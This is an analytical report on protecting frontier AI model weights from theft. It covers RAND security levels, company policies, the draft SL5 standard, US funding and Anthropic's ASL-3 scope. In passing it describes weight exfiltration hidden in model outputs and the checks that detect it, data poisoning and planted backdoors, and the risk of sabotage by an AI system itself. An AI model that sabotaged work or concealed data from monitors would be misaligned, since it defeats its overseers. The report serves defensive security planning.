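Google is the only developer in METR's comparison whose quoted policy assigns RAND's numbers. The others describe the protection of weights in several ways.

| Developer | What its policy offers | Attackers it names |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Its own security levels 1 to 4 | From level 2, criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups |
| Microsoft | Protection that rises with the model's risk | At "high" risk, most cybercrime groups and insiders |
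| Magic | Measures based on the RAND report, without a level | Non-state actors, and "eventually" states |
| xAI | Standards it says it has already put in place | A "motivated non-state actor" |
| Meta | Tighter access as risk rises, up to what is "commercially practicable" | Hackers in general |
| OpenAI, Amazon, Cohere, NVIDIA | Practices, controls or limits on access | No specific class as a target |

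Anthropic is missing from the table because it has its own scale, which it has revised several times since METR made its comparison (Anthropic, 2026). The South Korean company Naver is missing because METR found nothing on weight security in its policy.

Microsoft's wording is close to RAND's definition of SL3. Even without the number, readers can see that Microsoft's target for high-risk models is, on paper, more demanding than the level 2 Google was then recommending for weapons and cyberattacks. Part of the common language therefore works without the labels, because naming an attacker conveys most of what a level does.

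Security level numbers can mislead when companies define them differently. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, also has a "security level 2", but its version should make theft "highly unlikely" even for state-sponsored groups. That is far beyond RAND's SL2, and arguably beyond SL3. An official who compared G42 with Google DeepMind by number would think they were aiming for the same thing. G42's upper levels are also hard to tell apart. Levels 3 and 4 should both resist concerted, state-supported attempts to steal the weights, but as written, only level 3 also covers key algorithmic secrets.

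All this makes Google's appeal to the whole field hard to act on. To know whether the field had reached level 4, someone would have to translate a dozen policies into RAND's terms, and several don't contain enough detail for that.

### Two people discuss SL5

Even people who use the same label from the same report may mean different things by it. In an online discussion about what to do once AI makes AI research ten times faster, one commenter wrote that developers would need "state proof" security, meaning SL5. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated progress. A tenfold speedup is more than "substantial", so the two positions don't directly conflict, but the scale lets readers see how far apart they are.

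A second commenter replied that no security is fully proof against states. They also asked which SL5 this was, since other security standards use similar labels. The first commenter dropped the word "fully" and explained that they meant an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years.

The second commenter took "top-priority" to mean one of the three highest priorities of the entire Chinese state, alongside the state's survival. They said no set of measures, and certainly not RAND's, would give 80 percent protection against that. The first commenter replied that they had meant one of the year's three highest-priority cyberattacks, and quoted RAND's definition of OC5. The second agreed that this was a weaker attacker than they had assumed, but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in regular use against such an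 operation for two years.

RAND's text helped by settling which attacker they were discussing. They still disagreed about whether anyone can stop that attacker, as do RAND's own experts. But the first commenter added the 80 to 90 percent and the two years; RAND's definition gives neither a probability nor a period. Someone else could ask for SL5 with a much lower probability in mind.

The second commenter, who had worked in formal security, predicted from experience that organizations would ask what a certain level of assurance requires and then refuse to do it. They would instead build something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. A shared definition makes that substitution easier to describe, but someone still has to inspect the organization to notice it.

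### When nobody checks

Google doesn't claim in its framework to have reached any level, and it doesn't commit to the levels it recommends. If a model crosses a threshold, Google can continue developing or releasing it with weaker security than recommended, as long as it judges that security adequate. The reasons it gives for such a judgment include that its protection matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, and that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

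The comparison with other models is the more worrying of the two. If three labs with equally capable models all follow this rule and one protects its weights at level 2, the other two can point to it and call level 2 adequate, whatever the recommendation is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors, as several companies do, could weaken standards across the industry. It scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the reviewers found the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them.

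Google requires a safety case (a written argument that someone can assess) for the safeguards on a released model once the model reaches a critical level. For the security of the weights, it refers to penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and "other kinds of assessments". It doesn't promise to have an outsider judge which level its systems have reached, or to publish the result.

The common language therefore lets outsiders criticize a company's security target, but they still can't tell whether the company has met it. Nevo could show from published documents alone that level 2 was too low for the attackers he had in mind. If Google announced that it had reached 2+, he could explain what the claim ought to mean, but he would need access to Google's systems to verify it.

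This gives companies a reason to overclaim. In the policy that METR quotes, xAI says it already has standards "sufficient to prevent" theft by a motivated non-state actor. That claim isn't qualified by "likely" or "most", so on paper it promises more protection against outside criminals than RAND's wording for SL3. A customer who compared xAI's policy with Google's might conclude that xAI's weights are safer, although neither document contains the evidence to decide.

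## The draft Security Level 5 standard: levels as a way to set lead times

A lab that waits for a dangerous capability before choosing specific protections, as Google's policy allows, would start too late for SL5. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to start now on the parts of SL5 that take longest: shielded buildings, special chips and carefully vetted staff. In March 2026 the task force published version 0.1 of a standard for SL5, written by Thiergart and colleagues.

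The Task Force began in March 2025 and belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. In May 2025 Thiergart described a group of around 40 people. By the time of the draft, the technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center operators. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. They also state that being listed doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document. The involvement of lab staff in the draft doesn't commit any lab to building anything.

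### What a lab would have to build

The draft assumes RAND's OC5 attacker, who has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Besides model weights, Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and its outputs (which an attacker could use to copy it). Each company decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection.

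The draft standard is mainly meant for a lab that has nearly automated AI research. Its design depends on the expectation that such a lab will earn more from models that do research internally than from models it sells to customers. The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, so a lab couldn't use it to sell access to a model over the internet. Within the network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated networks that each occupy a single site, run only approved and signed code, and have a hardware limit on how much data can leave. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could keep running its models for users under SL5. The draft allows this for users inside the network.

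Version 0.1 covers only the measures that a lab has to plan years ahead. Its building requirements borrow from ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling have to form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Equipment racks that process the protected models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping radio signal by a factor of ten billion.

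The chips must prevent their host computer from reading their memory, encrypt what they send to each other, and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to design these features in before production, so a lab that wants them must ask years in advance. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the host computer's processor, and commercial chip makers don't try to defend against physical attacks.

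Staff vetting has five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart said in 2025 that the US government's security clearance process was too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. The draft therefore sets out a private substitute, including a disclosure form modeled on the government's. According to the draft, private vetting is probably not enough against this attacker, and labs may eventually need government help.

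### Paying early for an option

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to operate at SL5 now. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Task Force's web page about the project, gives the activation time as three to six months.

Shielded buildings and better chips mostly cost money, but cutting researchers off from the internet and splitting them into compartments slows their work every day. Thiergart warned that government-style compartments would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Treating SL5 as an option makes sense because it lets a lab spend the money early and put off the restrictions on researchers until the danger justifies them.

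RAND generally recommends that an organization have mature, effective versions of one level's controls before it spends on the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. But if an organization needs to reach several levels within a few years, RAND advises it to identify the slow measures from the higher levels and start them in parallel. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues suggested starting with physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, hardware that holds weights and only answers requests, and isolated networks for training and research. The Task Force's draft includes the bandwidth limits and the isolated networks, and its chip requirements serve much the same purpose as the hardware RAND proposed.

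RAND's general rule still matters for anyone who takes the exception. A working copy of the draft, which Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026, has 43 controls. They say SL5 also needs many others, including most of those in existing high-security government baselines. Suppose a lab finishes its shielded building in 2028 but still has gaps at SL3. When it decides to switch SL5 on, it has six months to close those gaps, add everything from SL4 and move its research onto a disconnected network. The lab would have paid for an expensive building without gaining a realistic option to reach SL5 in that time. Thiergart and colleagues don't break the six months into steps, so readers can't judge how much work they expect a lab to have finished beforehand.

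The option to activate SL5 is also worth little if the company uses it too late. The draft sets no trigger, and the company decides which models need SL5 and when to activate it. If a competitor is a few weeks behind, the company's leaders will have a strong reason to delay activation because it slows their researchers down.

### Counting back from 2029

A lab can count back from a target date to find out when to start each slow project. It takes the date when SL5 should be active, subtracts six months for activation, then subtracts the time the project takes. Thiergart and colleagues say only that these projects take years, so the table assumes, for illustration, 30 months for a building, 24 months for chip design, and 12 months to set up vetting and put the first staff through it.

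| SL5 on by | Slow parts ready by | Start building (30 months) | Start chip design (24 months) | Start vetting (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | July 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| January 1, 2028 | July 1, 2027 | January 2025 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| January 1, 2029 | July 1, 2028 | January 2026 | July 2026 | July 2027 |
| January 1, 2030 | July 1, 2029 | January 2027 | July 2027 | July 2028 |

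To reach SL5 by January 1, 2029, a lab had to start work on its building in January 2026, two months before the draft came out, and start its chip work in July 2026. As of December 2026, both dates have passed, and only the vetting program could still start on time.

The Task Force's target is looser than that, though, because "by 2028/2029" could mean the end of 2029, and a lab that starts building in January 2027 would then be just in time. The Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile page from 2026, gives 2028 as the target. When Thiergart spoke in May 2025, she wanted the option within three years, "ideally shorter", and thought the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years. Whether a lab that hasn't begun is late depends on which date is used, so anyone who plans with the level needs to choose one.

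The assumed durations matter just as much. If a lab could convert an existing building in 18 months, it could start in January 2027 and still be ready by January 2029. But after 24 months of chip design, someone still has to manufacture the chips, deliver them and test a sample, as the draft requires. If that takes another nine months, the chip project had to begin in October 2025. The only sourced figure for the whole effort is RAND's rough estimate of five years, which would put the start in January 2024, before RAND published its report.

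The lab also needs all three projects to finish. If each has an 80 percent chance of being on time and delays in one don't affect the others, the chance that all three are on time is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. A careful planner would start even earlier to allow some slack.

A more awkward problem for anyone who wants to start building is that Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much shielding the racks need, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also don't know whether a lab can secure long-distance network links against a state. If it can't, it will have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, and training one model across several sites may become impractical. The lab might then need one very large site instead of three smaller ones.

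An architect needs answers to these questions early, because a level's list of software settings is easy to correct later, but moving a wall or enlarging a power supply after construction is expensive. So for the slowest measures, a planning benchmark needs to be more exact than a shared vocabulary does. The draft standard states openly what is still unknown, which limits the false precision, but a lab following the schedule would have had to commit money before those answers were available.

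### The forecasts moved

The target also has to be early enough for the lab the authors have in mind. Their own evidence already made 2029 look late. They note that OpenAI expected automated researchers by 2028, and they cite a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation on its own. The later end of that range is January 2028. The SL5 Task Force also says on its web page that, on the default path, labs will likely automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

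Some forecasts from the time of the draft left more time to prepare. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Research involves more than writing code, so someone who shared this forecast could reasonably have expected a lab that reached SL5 in late 2028 to be ready around the right time.

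By November the same group had changed its mind. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. The term means roughly the point where a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group's biggest piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

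If they are right, the top two rows of the table apply. To have SL5 on by July 2027, a lab with every slow part ready would need to decide by January 2027, and it would have had to start construction by July 2024. No lab can meet that schedule now unless it began long before the draft existed or can build much faster than the table assumes. Even July 2027 may be too late, since the draft is meant for a lab *approaching* full automation, which comes before the forecast milestone.

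The forecast could easily be wrong. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the same METR estimate. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others are skeptical. If the skeptics are right, 2029 may be early enough.

But the size of the revision is a problem for the plan whichever forecast turns out to be right. Lifland and colleagues study the question full time, yet less than three months before their November update, even their most aggressive published forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. A lab that needs six months to switch SL5 on has to see the danger at least six months ahead, so it would have to act on weak evidence or accept that it may be late.

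SL5 would still have some value if it arrived after the first automated researchers, because the lab would go on to train stronger models that also need protection. It would have less value if someone had already stolen one of those first models and could use it to develop stronger ones. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and maybe the weights. They urge companies to pause or slow down, which would also allow more time to build SL5 facilities. Without a slowdown, a lab worried about 2027 should not count on a facility that opens in 2029. It would do better to spend the next few months on the quicker measures RAND called urgent in 2024, such as cutting the number of people who can access the weights.

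### From a schedule to a catalog of controls

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an "overlay", a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's existing catalog of security controls. The catalog has blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, one control requires entry vestibules with two sets of doors at locations the organization chooses. The overlay keeps that text and fills in the locations as every entrance and exit of a protected area. For other controls, it adds a few paragraphs on how they apply to AI chips or model weights.

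The draft standard is an overlay because high-security organizations already use the catalog and can adopt an overlay more easily than a new system, and because readers can see exactly what SL5 adds. These are good reasons, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think tank's analysis of gaps in existing standards, also recommends an overlay on a proven baseline until there is a standard specifically for AI data centers.

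The format also makes a plan look and work much more like a set of rules. In its agenda for a July 2026 workshop on AI data center security, NIST (2026) scheduled Thiergart to present SL5 as "a new Overlay" in a session on standards and guidelines. The next talk, by Jair Aguirre of RAND, was titled "RAND SL3 Standard", which seems inconsistent with RAND's 2024 disclaimer. In the same session, a speaker from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, was due to present a security standard framework for AI data centers. The next day's program included a second overlay from the Task Force, for the government's rules on secure rooms. NIST also published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) that month.

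None of this forces a company to do anything. NIST says organizations don't have to use the overlays it is writing for AI systems and can treat them as a starting point. Still, a customer or government agency could easily copy a numbered list of controls into a contract, which would be much harder with RAND's definition of SL5.

Before bidding, a builder needs to know how thick the shielding should be, not just that the facility must stop 1,000 state hackers. A chip maker needs a list of features. Planning for lead times therefore requires specifications, and an inspector can check whether they are met. So using the levels for planning produces much of what a certification scheme would need, even if the planners never wanted one.

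### The company as its own inspector

The draft includes an accreditation authority, who decides whether a secure room meets the rules. Under ICD 705 this is a government official, but Thiergart and colleagues give the job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. They also replace "classified information" with the company's protected models and secrets, and government clearances with the top tier of their private vetting scheme.

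A security chief employed by the company may find it hard to refuse accreditation to an expensive building that is holding up a training run. The draft standard acknowledges this problem, and its open questions include whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. There were few alternatives for a first draft, because no government program exists to accredit a private lab's AI buildings for SL5, and creating one could take longer than the building work. Using an outside auditor could be a compromise.

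Under self-accreditation, some controls are more prone to checklist compliance than others. Shielding is fairly safe from it because an engineer can measure whether a rack blocks 100 decibels across the required range of frequencies, and a second engineer should get the same result. The use of two encryption devices from different suppliers is also easy to verify.

The bandwidth limit on an enclave is much easier to satisfy in name only, because each company sets its own figure. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and a thief can use the whole outgoing channel, stealing them would take about 19 days at 10 megabits per second and about five years at 0.1 megabits per second. A company could enforce either limit in hardware and its security chief could sign off on it, but only the lower limit makes theft impractically slow. The draft says the limit should make theft infeasible within an acceptable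 time, so an honest chief would reject the higher figure, though one under pressure could argue that guards would notice the theft within 19 days.

Screening outside data for hidden attacks raises a different problem. Thiergart and colleagues require it, partly so that labs will invest in better methods, but they state that the best available methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, the kind SL5 is meant to address. A lab that installs a weak filter and keeps the paperwork can still mark the control as complete.

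A lab could also meet all 43 controls and still be far from SL5, since version 0.1 leaves out everything a lab can do quickly. It could truthfully announce that it complies with the draft SL5 standard, and many readers would take that to mean it has SL5. It would be more informative for the lab to announce how many months it would need to put SL5 in place if it decided to do so today, and which project is holding it up. Outsiders could compare that estimate with construction progress and chip deliveries, and the lab could test part of it by disconnecting one research team for a few weeks.

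## The proposal for a national security sprint: levels as a guide to investment

A lab that starts early on shielded buildings and special chips has to pay for them years before it knows whether it will need them. Nevo expects companies to spend too little on them. In August 2025 he proposed that the US government lead a "national AI security sprint" toward SL5 over two to three years. He directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, 2026), so he was asking for public money to reach a goal he had helped define, which is a reason to check how much the level contributes to the plan.

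### Why companies might spend too little

Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property, but much of the harm from a break-in would fall on other people. He gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden backdoor in an AI system to exploit in a war, which wouldn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a $200 million security measure would lower the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. The measure is worth only $50 million to the company, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. But it is worth $550 million to society as a whole, so a government that paid the remaining $150 million would spend much less than the public would gain.

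His second reason is that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. A subsidy helps less here because SL5 also slows research, and a grant can't make up the lost time. A rule that applied to every competitor could remove the disadvantage, at least within one country. Nevo leaves open whether the government should eventually require companies to adopt the new protections, reward them for doing so, or leave the choice to them. For now he wants optionality, as the SL5 Task Force does.

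Nevo cites companies' public commitments, including the Google DeepMind recommendation he criticized, as evidence that they are underinvesting. Published commitments are a poor guide to what companies spend. The economic argument doesn't depend on them, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

### What the government would pay for

Nevo wants the White House's National Security Council and its science office to coordinate the work, which he divides into five areas.

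| Area | Main proposals | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit AI companies' code and everything it depends on; develop tools to rewrite insecure programs; prove mathematically that key programs behave as intended | National Security Agency (NSA); DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Hardware | Make protection against tampering and leaking signals cheaper to build into ordinary equipment; research new secure components; trace parts from factory to data center | DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department and others |
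| Personnel | Screen staff with sensitive access; tighten access to the weights; help staff who receive threats | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, with other agencies |
| Facilities | Study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, build small prototypes, then build at full scale | Defense and Energy Departments, with others |
| Operations | Attack important AI systems every quarter, as a hostile state would; collect and share intelligence on threats | NSA, US Cyber Command, the CIA and other intelligence agencies |

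A company can't do several of these things alone. The government has kept some of its anti-tampering technology to itself because the technology is sensitive. Screening may require changes to employment law, and Nevo sees a precedent for such changes in nuclear regulation. In the quarterly exercises, government hackers would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the logins of real insiders, which goes well beyond what commercial testers can offer.

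The data centers are the largest item. The prototypes would run models but not train them, and in an emergency could house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. The government would own the full-scale sites and run them through partnerships with companies, much as it runs the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Nevo estimates that the full-scale data centers would cost "tens of billions" of dollars but gives no price for the other four areas. Congress could use his proposal to decide what to buy, but not how to divide a budget between, say, shielded buildings and better staff screening.

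### What Washington has done since

Congress and the White House have taken up several of these ideas, mostly without funding them. The December 2025 annual defense policy law has two relevant provisions. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, including the model weights. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states.

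Neither provision appropriates any funds. Section 1513 does address competition, since every company selling AI to the Pentagon would face the same framework. But lawmakers also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the prospect of slowing AI development, the same concern that makes companies hesitate.

President Trump came closer to Nevo's list in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave officials 90 days to plan how national security agencies would get enough computing power, and said the plan should include AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". He gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies on threat intelligence, test attacks, staff vetting and security research that companies can't do alone. But the new facilities are meant for the government's own users. The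 memorandum doesn't mention any RAND security level, and all of it depends on Congress providing the money.

The largest sum under discussion is the $29.5 billion the Pentagon requested for an "AI Arsenal" in fiscal 2027, which is about the amount Nevo had in mind. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the Pentagon plans to build hardened data centers at several sites, accredited for the most sensitive intelligence, and fill them with AI supercomputers. Much of the money would buy computing power, so the total doesn't indicate how much would go to security. The Pentagon also doesn't tie the request to SL5.

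The request relied at least partly on a separate bill with $350 billion in one-time defense money. In June, *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the bill looked unlikely. The White House also asked for $87.6 billion in emergency funds that month. *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) pointed out that this emergency request had no dedicated money for the AI software in the president's directives. Lackey's company sells such software, and his complaint is about tools for commanders, not the protection of weights. Senators moved nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money, about a fifth of the $350 billion, into their regular defense bill for fiscal 2027 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). A committee's bill isn't law, so it didn't settle whether the AI Arsenal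 would get its money.

Two of the Energy Department's laboratories have also begun work on AI data centers. FedScoop reported that Oak Ridge had set up an institute that deals mainly with cooling, system design and the power grid, with some work on supply chains and cybersecurity. Pacific Northwest asked companies how to design, build and run a high-performance AI data center. This is useful engineering, but it differs from Nevo's feasibility study, which would examine whether anyone can run a large AI data center that keeps out the strongest states.

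### From a level to a budget

A lab or a government can make a first draft of a budget by comparing a level's list of measures with those already in place. A lab that has completed SL3 and wants to reach SL4 would need to add, among other things, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, a stronger insider threat program and two more independent layers of security.

The comparison also shows which security measures a lab can buy and which ones someone still has to invent. RAND said in 2024 that several SL5 measures didn't exist yet, and recommended developing a device that would hold a model securely and only answer requests. Public money makes the most sense for inventions like this, because every lab could use the device once it existed, but no single lab has much reason to pay for its rivals' security.

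Researchers can start from the same kind of gap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aimed to help labs move from SL3 to SL4. It deals with a thief who controls one of the servers that answer customers and could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. To prevent this, the paper checks answers by re-running the model on a separate, trusted server. A model picks its words partly at random, but given the same random numbers, the second server should produce almost exactly the same answer. Small rounding differences remain, so the thief can still hide data, but only in changes that look like rounding differences.

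They tested this on four openly available models. On the largest, which has 30 billion parameters, the thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing data, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. They calculated that stealing a one-terabyte model from a data center that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The researchers took their goal from RAND's scale but had to choose their own measure of progress, because the definition of SL4 doesn't include a time. One possible measure is RAND's example of an SL4 cap on outgoing data, 5 percent of the weights per year, which would make a full copy take 20 years. A thief limited to 0.5 percent of a terabyte a day could still take almost two copies a year. The two limits aren't strictly comparable, since RAND's cap covers all outgoing data and the 0.5 percent is only the hidden part. Still,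 a 200-fold improvement could leave a lab well short of SL4.

The researchers note that a slow theft may leave the thief with an outdated model. That would frustrate a commercial rival but not someone who wants the model for a weapon, if Nevo is right that old models remain dangerous. A longer theft at least gives guards more time to notice, though none of this stops an employee from walking out with a backup disk.

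### Three routes to the same weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say organizations can use the levels to "identify gaps, and prioritize investments". A list is much better for finding gaps than for deciding which investments should come first.

RAND warns that separate kinds of attack can act as independent paths to the weights. Suppose thieves can reach a lab's weights by hacking its software, bribing an employee or tampering with a supplier's equipment. If each of these three routes carries a 20 percent chance of theft per year, the chance of a year without any theft is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so the total risk is about 49 percent. The table shows how different spending choices change that risk.

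| Yearly risk by route | What the lab does | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20% | Nothing | 49% |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | Cuts one route to 2% | 37% |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | Halves all three | 27% |
| 50%, 5%, 5% | Nothing | 55% |
| 50%, 5%, 5% | Closes both 5% routes completely | 50% |
| 50%, 5%, 5% | Halves all three | 29% |
| 50%, 5%, 5% | Cuts the worst route to 5% | 14% |

When the routes are equally dangerous, spreading the money works better. Cutting one route from 20 percent to 2 percent still leaves the lab with a 37 percent risk, and even a perfect defense on that route would only bring the total down to 36 percent. The comparison is fair if each halving of a risk costs about the same, because going from 20 to 2 percent takes slightly more than three halvings. In practice the first halving is often cheaper than the third, which favors spreading the money even more.

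The calculation assumes that thieves try all three routes. The case for improving all three is stronger if a thief can make only one attempt, because that thief will pick the easiest route. Securing one of three equal routes then achieves nothing, since the other two still offer a 20 percent chance of success. Halving the chance on each route cuts the thief's chance to 10 percent.

A level is a good guide to investment because its list covers software, staff, buildings and suppliers, which discourages a lab from spending everything on the one problem its engineers find interesting. It could do the same for a government. For example, the AI Arsenal's accredited buildings would make spying and break-ins harder, but they wouldn't do much about a bribed administrator.

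The second half of the table shows that the number of completed measures can be a poor guide to risk. Suppose a level had 60 measures, 20 for each route, and the lab completed all 40 for the two minor routes. Even if those measures worked perfectly, the lab would still face a 50 percent risk every year with two-thirds of the list complete. If it had instead worked only on the dangerous route and cut that risk to 5 percent, its total risk would have fallen to 14 percent with a third of the measures in place. RAND's lists don't weight the measures, so the lab couldn't use them to work out which third to choose.

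Real routes also overlap more than these do. Reducing the number of people with access to the weights lowers the risk from dishonest employees, and RAND notes that it also helps against hackers who pose as employees. Such a measure deserves more money than one that works equally well against only one route, but the list shows each as a single item.

### Which measures do the most work

Weighting the measures by importance would solve this problem if people could agree on the weights, but RAND's experts agreed less on which measures matter most than on which belong in a level. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would badly hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Experts disagreed widely about how much these measures would help, whether labs needed them and what they would cost.

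This complicates budgeting, because choosing between two measures requires knowing roughly what each one costs and how much risk it removes. The experts disagreed most about both at the most expensive levels. Ten of them could tell a finance ministry that nearly every item in a plan for SL5 belonged there, and the ministry still wouldn't know which half to keep if it could afford only half.

It is reasonable to start with the measures RAND's experts broadly agreed on: confidential computing, defenses against insiders, and the basic infrastructure that security teams need to monitor their systems and make other defenses work. Work on all three can begin before a government builds an SL5 data center.

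Beyond that, a government should pay for evidence before it pays for the most expensive items. Nevo's plan already puts a feasibility study and small prototypes before full-scale construction. The quarterly attacks would help even more, because they would show which routes work against a particular lab. If the testers kept getting in with one employee's login, for example, thicker shielding would be a poor use of the next billion dollars. Construction is slow, and there may not be time to wait for the results before starting, so a government might choose a site and begin the design while the tests continue.

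## Anthropic's security commitments: what happens when a level becomes a promise

A lab that misses a security level it only planned to reach hasn't broken a promise, but Anthropic made a promise when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, Anthropic could release some models only after reaching a certain security level.

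The policy tied required safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has a deployment standard against misuse of the product and a security standard against theft of the weights.

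### What ASL-3 covers

Early versions of the policy prescribed specific controls. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with an overall standard and general criteria for meeting it. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the change as more flexible. In RAND's terms, Anthropic dropped most of the list of controls but kept the goal, which was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it specified which attackers it meant.

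The table shows the scope since May 2025. The last column is only a rough comparison, because the two scales don't correspond.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3? | Closest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | Yes | SL3 |
| States using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | SL2 or SL3 |
| Insiders without access to systems that process the weights | Yes | SL3 |
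| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No | SL3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and novel attack methods | No | SL4 |
| States that specifically target Anthropic | No | SL4 or SL5 |

ASL-3 is close to RAND's SL3 in protecting against outsiders but weaker against insiders, because it doesn't cover the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic could therefore meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3, so the outside ratings of December 2026 that placed it below SL3 don't by themselves show that Anthropic broke its promise.

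### A narrower promise in May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed the standard, but applied it as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out. On May 14 it had narrowed the set of attackers the standard covers. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic defined sophistication by access, so an ordinary engineer who can request an hour on a system that processes the weights counts as sophisticated. The standard wouldn't cover theft by any of the 50 employees in Nevo's calculation, since all of them could read the weights.

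Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reproduces. It argued that the weapons threat depends on many people having an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore hardly affect the risk. For models that speed up AI research, it said the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which requires no theft.

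The argument about weapons has the same gap as Google's, since one employee could post the weights online. Anthropic couldn't recall the weights the way it could patch a jailbreak. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, Anthropic warned that stolen weights could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" at the center of its threat model.

The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic was narrowing its own obligation just as it came due. That doesn't prove Anthropic changed the requirement because it couldn't meet it, but an outsider can't rule that out. If RAND narrowed SL3, by contrast, people would only have to learn a new definition.

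### What Anthropic offered as evidence

In its activation report, Anthropic described more than 100 new controls. Access to the weights requires a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and it expires automatically. Staff computers block unapproved software. Limits on outgoing data, which RAND puts at SL4, were in place in "preliminary" form. The company expected these limits to make theft very difficult "over time", so they evidently did not yet have that effect.

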